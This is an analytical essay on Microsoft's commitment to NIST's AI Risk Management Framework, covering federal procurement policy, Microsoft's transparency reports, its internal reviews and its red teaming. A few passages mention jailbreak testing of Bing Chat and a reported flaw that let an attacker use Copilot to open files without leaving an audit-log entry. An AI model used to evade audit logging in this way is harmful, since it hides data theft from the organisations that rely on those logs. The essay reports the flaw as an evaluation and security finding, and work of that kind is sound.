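President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In its section on the government's own use of AI, he told OMB to advise agencies on "independent evaluation of vendors' claims" about both how well a product works and how well the supplier has reduced its risks (Federal Register, 2023). The section doesn't require suppliers to attest to anything. Independent evaluation was a better idea than Microsoft's, because an agency that buys software to sort benefit claims learns much more from running it on a thousand old claims than from the supplier's statement that it follows a flexible framework.

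In September 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set similar rules in *M-24-18*. Agencies evaluating AI that could affect rights or safety had to use test data they had defined themselves and withhold it from the supplier where practicable. OMB pointed agencies to the AI RMF for "advice and best practices", a much smaller role than Microsoft had wanted for it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code. OMB's memo lasted about ten weeks longer, until OMB's new director, Vought (2025), replaced it on 3 April with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The replacement did not mention the AI RMF but kept the agencies' own testing, in much the same words, so both administrations decided that agencies should test what they buy, despite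 having very different views on AI regulation.

The proposals for NIST and for agencies did a little better. Biden gave NIST more work on the framework, including a companion document on generative AI, but no programme office. He also had OMB set minimum practices, partly derived from the AI RMF, for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. These included a human review and a remedy for people who receive an adverse decision. That is close to the right to contest decisions that Microsoft had asked NIST for in 2022 without success. The minimum practices were for the government's own agencies, but Vought, who kept them for "high-impact" uses, told agencies to write contracts that ensure compliance, so the practices now affect suppliers to some extent. Agencies must also complete an impact assessment for such uses, and Vought advised them to get the necessary information from the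 supplier. A requirement for agencies to follow the framework itself was still only a bill in Congress in March 2026.

Standard contract language has come closest to being adopted, though Microsoft deserves little of the credit. Before Microsoft made its proposal, Congress had already told OMB in a 2022 law to find a way to align AI contracts with federal guidance. In 2024 and 2025, OMB encouraged agencies to share sample clauses. GSA then drafted a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contracting officers would have to include in every GSA contract for AI. GSA released the draft in March 2026 and a revised version on 17 June. The clause was still a proposal when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it on 20 July in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

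Microsoft had asked for voluntary language that would commit suppliers to the framework's main recommendations. GSA's revised clause would be compulsory for contractors that process government data with large language models. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), an alert from the law firm Venable, describes the clause as covering data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

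### Was Microsoft binding itself or promoting a standard?

On a generous reading, Microsoft bound itself before asking for others to be bound. No law required it to adopt the framework, and neither did the eight commitments it shared with six other companies at the White House. It could have stopped at those commitments if it had wanted only good publicity. Instead, it set a date, included ordinary products as well as frontier models, and said it would vouch for the result in contracts.

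A more sceptical reading is that Microsoft was promoting a standard it already met. It had supplied some of the framework's wording, considered its own rules closely aligned with it, and had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. If federal agencies had bought only from suppliers that attested to the AI RMF, Microsoft would have had little to do, while a smaller competitor might have had to build a programme from nothing. Microsoft did, however, suggest that the NIST office help small and medium-sized organisations. In *The AI Moment*, its slides for state policymakers, Microsoft also listed procurement and the AI RMF among the possible subjects for an executive order or a law.

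Both readings are probably true. Companies often lobby for rules they already follow, and the public can gain if the rules are good. The sceptical reading better fits the promise to implement the framework, because Microsoft thought it had mostly done so already and nobody could have shown that it had failed. The generous reading fits the promise about contracts. Microsoft's close alignment with the framework didn't give its customers a written statement they could rely on in a dispute, and putting one in their contracts would have exposed the company to a new risk.

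## Has Microsoft done what it promised?

Microsoft has kept its promise to publish transparency reports. It has also done a lot of work that fits the AI RMF, though it hasn't shown how much of the framework that work covers. It has given the least evidence of keeping its promise to attest to alignment with the framework in customers' contracts. It doesn't mention that promise in its 2025 account of its customer commitments or in its 2026 report.

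### Three reports in three years

Microsoft published its first transparency report in May 2024 and its second, the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), about a year later. The third, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), was out by 2 September 2026, when Mitchell's trade-press article *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (2026) covered it.

The 2025 and 2026 reports describe how Microsoft's governance works and is changing, with case studies, as the company said they would. But Microsoft writes the reports and chooses the cases, and in both years it chose products that it went on to release. A case in which reviewers stopped a product would be better evidence of whether they have any power. Microsoft has such cases. For example, it refused to provide facial recognition to a Californian police department.

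By its own account, Microsoft also met the only firm deadline in its July 2023 commitments, which was to start labelling AI-generated images by the end of that year. It wrote that by 2023 it was automatically attaching signed records of origin to images from OpenAI's DALL-E models in products such as Bing Image Creator and Paint. Outsiders can check this fairly easily by making an image and reading its metadata.

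### From NIST's vocabulary to Microsoft's rules

In May 2023 Microsoft said it would implement the framework over the summer. Later that year, in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that it was "realizing our commitment" to do so. The paper describes what Microsoft was already doing, using the names of the framework's four functions throughout.

Bing Chat was one example. Under Map, testers had attacked both OpenAI's model and the finished product. Under Measure, the team had built metrics for harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Under Manage, it had filtered the output and limited the number of exchanges in a session so that conversations wouldn't drift.

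In February 2024 Microsoft (2024) answered a NIST request for information that covered generative AI. Microsoft said it had "committed to implementing" the framework and listed its practices under each of the framework's functions, from impact assessments (Map) to incident response (Manage).

Some of these practices, such as impact assessments, existed before the framework, and outsiders can't tell from such a list what Microsoft did differently because of the framework. Microsoft's later wording is no firmer. It used "leverage" in 2025 and "align" in 2026, and neither word shows whether the work is finished.

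The best evidence of real change is the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft rewrote in 2025–2026. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company analysed more than a hundred enacted and proposed laws. Microsoft arranged the 2022 version by its six principles, but it describes the new version's contents as "map, measure, and manage requirements", so the rules that product teams have to follow now use NIST's terms.

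The new Standard has two chapters:

- The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. It has separate requirements for models, for platform services on which customers build their own products, and for finished applications.
- The Deployer Chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, whether for its own employees or for people who use its websites and products.

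Core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as frontier models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software) and chatbots that people might become emotionally attached to. Microsoft's blog post launching the 2026 report, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), gives the example of systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, which get some of the company's most rigorous measures.

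The new Deployer Chapter covers Microsoft as a deployer of AI, the role its customers usually have. A team first reads the developer's documentation and checks whether the use is restricted or sensitive. Restricted uses can't go ahead, and sensitive ones need a review. The team then considers the intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates how likely and how serious the risks are, and records any remaining risk with its reason for proceeding. After launch it monitors the application and, where appropriate, reports problems to the developer.

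These steps would suit the restaurant in Microsoft's 2021 example, which screens CVs with a text-analysis service. The estimate of likelihood and seriousness is roughly what Map 5.1 calls for. But the restaurant has no specialists to consult on hard cases, as Microsoft teams do in the Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft published the full text of the Standard in 2022, so anyone could compare the Standard's goals with the framework. In the 2026 report, the company only summarises the new version. Its *Principles and approach* web page links to the Standard but doesn't give the version.

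In the 2026 report, too, Microsoft doesn't say which of the 72 subcategories it has adopted or rejected. It describes its progress only under each of the four functions and a release stage that it added. Alignment with the functions alone is easy to claim, because almost any competent programme has some rules, looks for risks, tests for them and acts on them. Microsoft could also keep making that claim after almost any revision of the framework, such as one that rewrote half the subcategories but kept the names of the functions.

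### How much reviewing, and to what effect?

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. In 2024 it had counted more than 1,300 such cases. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews, compared with a little over 200 in the eighteen months to January 2021. More than 30% of the recent sensitive cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, often in health care.

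These are Microsoft's own figures, and readers are taking them on trust. At least one of its other figures has a minor inconsistency. Microsoft wrote in the 2026 report that its training had reached "more than 20,000" engineers, policymakers and customers, but put the number at "nearly 20,000" in the web summary.

The number of reviews also doesn't show how thorough they were. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a tool then routes it to the requirements for its level of risk. This is sensible, since a new button in a spreadsheet doesn't need the same scrutiny as a health assistant, but it means that some of the 2,500 reviews were probably quite light. Microsoft doesn't say how many products its reviewers delayed or refused. Fifty refusals among the 450 sensitive cases would clearly show that the process has some effect. If there were none, the process might be mostly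 paperwork, or teams might have learned not to submit ideas that reviewers would refuse.

The case studies provide a little evidence. The most convincing one, in the 2025 report, concerns Phi-4, a family of small language models. Testers found that in 27% of test prompts, a Phi-4 model guessed things about people from their voices, such as their personality or where they came from. When the team added a system message (a standing instruction to the model) telling it not to, the rate fell to 0.4%. Here Microsoft mapped, measured and managed a risk, and published the numbers. Because it released the Phi models openly, an outside researcher could run a similar test. A developer who builds on the model could also leave the message out, so the fix depends partly on whoever deploys it.

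Microsoft gives fewer numbers in the 2026 case study of its image generators. Staff looked through more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2 and found "a very small number" that might be harmful. Without the exact number, readers can't tell how good that result is. The previous model, MAI-Image-1, could produce pictures of children from prompts that never mentioned them, so the team made a filter more sensitive, although this also blocked some harmless images.

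To its credit, Microsoft has pointed out a problem with all such measurements. In its February 2024 filing, it told NIST that the field lacked widely recognised ways to prove that a test measures what it is meant to. In 2026 it reported that its researchers had found "significant validity gaps" in common measures of red teaming and in the practice of using one AI system to grade another. A company could therefore carry out the whole Measure function conscientiously and still be wrong about how safe its product is.

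### Three of Microsoft's own requests

It is fair to judge Microsoft by three practices it urged on NIST in 2022: an inventory of AI systems, executive responsibility and impact assessments.

| Practice | What Microsoft reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Inventories of models and services, and a registry of deployed applications | Public documents on individual products |
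| Executive responsibility | A council of senior executives with two named leaders | The leaders' names and formal roles |
| Impact assessments | Required for generative AI in 2024; "risk assessments" in 2026 | The blank form from 2022 |

**Inventory.** In 2026 Microsoft referred to "existing AI model and service inventories" and to an internal registry in which teams record the intended uses and known limitations of applications they deploy. These probably satisfy Govern 1.6, the subcategory on inventories. But Microsoft doesn't say how many systems are on these lists or whether any are missing, and outsiders can see only some of the products that should be included. Microsoft had published 40 Transparency Notes by 2025, and in 2026 it added 20 "cards", a newer kind of document about its applications and platforms. The restaurant would find a document on Microsoft's website about the company's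 current text-analysis service, Azure Language in Foundry Tools.

**Executive responsibility.** Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. Its members are corporate vice presidents, whom Microsoft called "accountable executives" in 2025. A board committee also hears about progress, which goes beyond anything in NIST's subcategories. This structure shows who is supposed to answer for decisions, but we would need a name attached to a particular launch to see that someone did. In its case study of Copilot Health, a health assistant, Microsoft names the teams that assessed the product but no executive who approved its release.

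Microsoft once pressed NIST to adopt impact assessments, but it now says less about its own. In its February 2024 filing, it told NIST that the development of generative AI systems "begins with an impact assessment". In 2025 it still listed these assessments among its ways of finding risks. In 2026 it gave nearly the same list without them, and used the term only for two human rights studies it had commissioned. Product teams now carry out "risk assessments". Microsoft may only have changed the name, and the Deployer Chapter includes much of the same material. But the 2026 report doesn't make clear whether a reviewer must still approve a single document before development begins.

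### The statement in customers' contracts

In the 2025 report, Microsoft doesn't say that it now attests to its alignment with the AI RMF, even in the section on its AI Customer Commitments. That section describes its promise to defend customers against copyright claims over the output of certain AI products, and its help with the EU AI Act. In 2026 Microsoft discusses assurance and compliance at some length, again without mentioning the attestation.

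Such a statement could still exist in Microsoft's standard Product Terms, its Data Protection Addendum or a private contract, without Microsoft having written about it in a report. But in 2025 Microsoft reported that 738 hackathon projects included a focus on responsible AI. If it reported a detail that minor, it would probably also have reported keeping a promise that no law required it to make.

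The responsible AI contract terms that Microsoft describes mostly bind the customer. Its enterprise contracts include a code of conduct that requires customers to adopt practices such as human oversight and access controls. Microsoft has also updated the code to forbid social scoring, which the EU AI Act bans. A restaurant that screens CVs with AI under these terms would have to provide some human oversight, but Microsoft reports no matching promise to the restaurant about the AI RMF. The copyright commitment shows that Microsoft is willing to accept legal risk for customers in some cases.

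Microsoft advertises a different kind of assurance, certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft helped write this AI management standard and recommended it to NIST in 2021. It obtained certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in early 2025. By the time of the 2026 report, the list of certified products also included Microsoft Foundry, Security Copilot, Copilot Studio, GitHub Copilot, two versions of Dragon Copilot and Copilot Health.

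The ISO certificates are in one way better than the attestation Microsoft promised, because an independent auditor has checked the company's work instead of Microsoft vouching for itself. But the auditor checks whether Microsoft has a working system for managing risk under the ISO standard, and doesn't certify that it has achieved the outcomes in NIST's framework. The certificates also cover only listed products, whereas Microsoft promised to implement the AI RMF "across Microsoft". The list includes Foundry, but the 2026 report doesn't make clear whether that covers the text-analysis service among Foundry's tools.

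A certificate isn't a contractual promise either, so it would help the restaurant less in a dispute over its CV screening. But a customer who only wanted to know whether Microsoft manages AI risk well might reasonably prefer the certificate.

### What outsiders have seen

Microsoft lets some outsiders test its systems before release. In the year covered by the 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes that know about severe dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. It also has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. These arrangements go well beyond what Measure 1.3 calls for, but the report doesn't include what the testers found or what Microsoft changed as a result.

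In July 2023, Microsoft promised that experts from outside the product team would attack every high-risk system before deployment. Its internal AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The team tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024. But outsiders do not know how many systems counted as high-risk, so they cannot tell whether 100 operations were enough.

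Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review frontier models before their first release. In its paper for the UK summit, Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several models but named only GPT-4, so here too readers can't compare the models reviewed with those released.

People outside the company also report faults after release. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions and opened more than 600 full AI safety or security cases. It classified 13% of these cases as harm from the AI itself and 28% as not a vulnerability. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy, so the percentages are rough. It also says it has updated its whistleblowing policy to cover employees' concerns about AI, but it doesn't say how many employees have used the policy or what came of their reports.

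Outside researchers discovered the most serious failure in the 2026 report. An attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log, the record of who did what across Microsoft 365. A hospital or bank that relied on that log could have missed a theft of its records. Microsoft fixed the fault and searched more than 90 million entries in a second, more detailed set of logs to find out which customers might have been affected. It reported no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed attacks. Microsoft responded well, but outsiders cannot inspect the second set of logs to confirm that no data was stolen.
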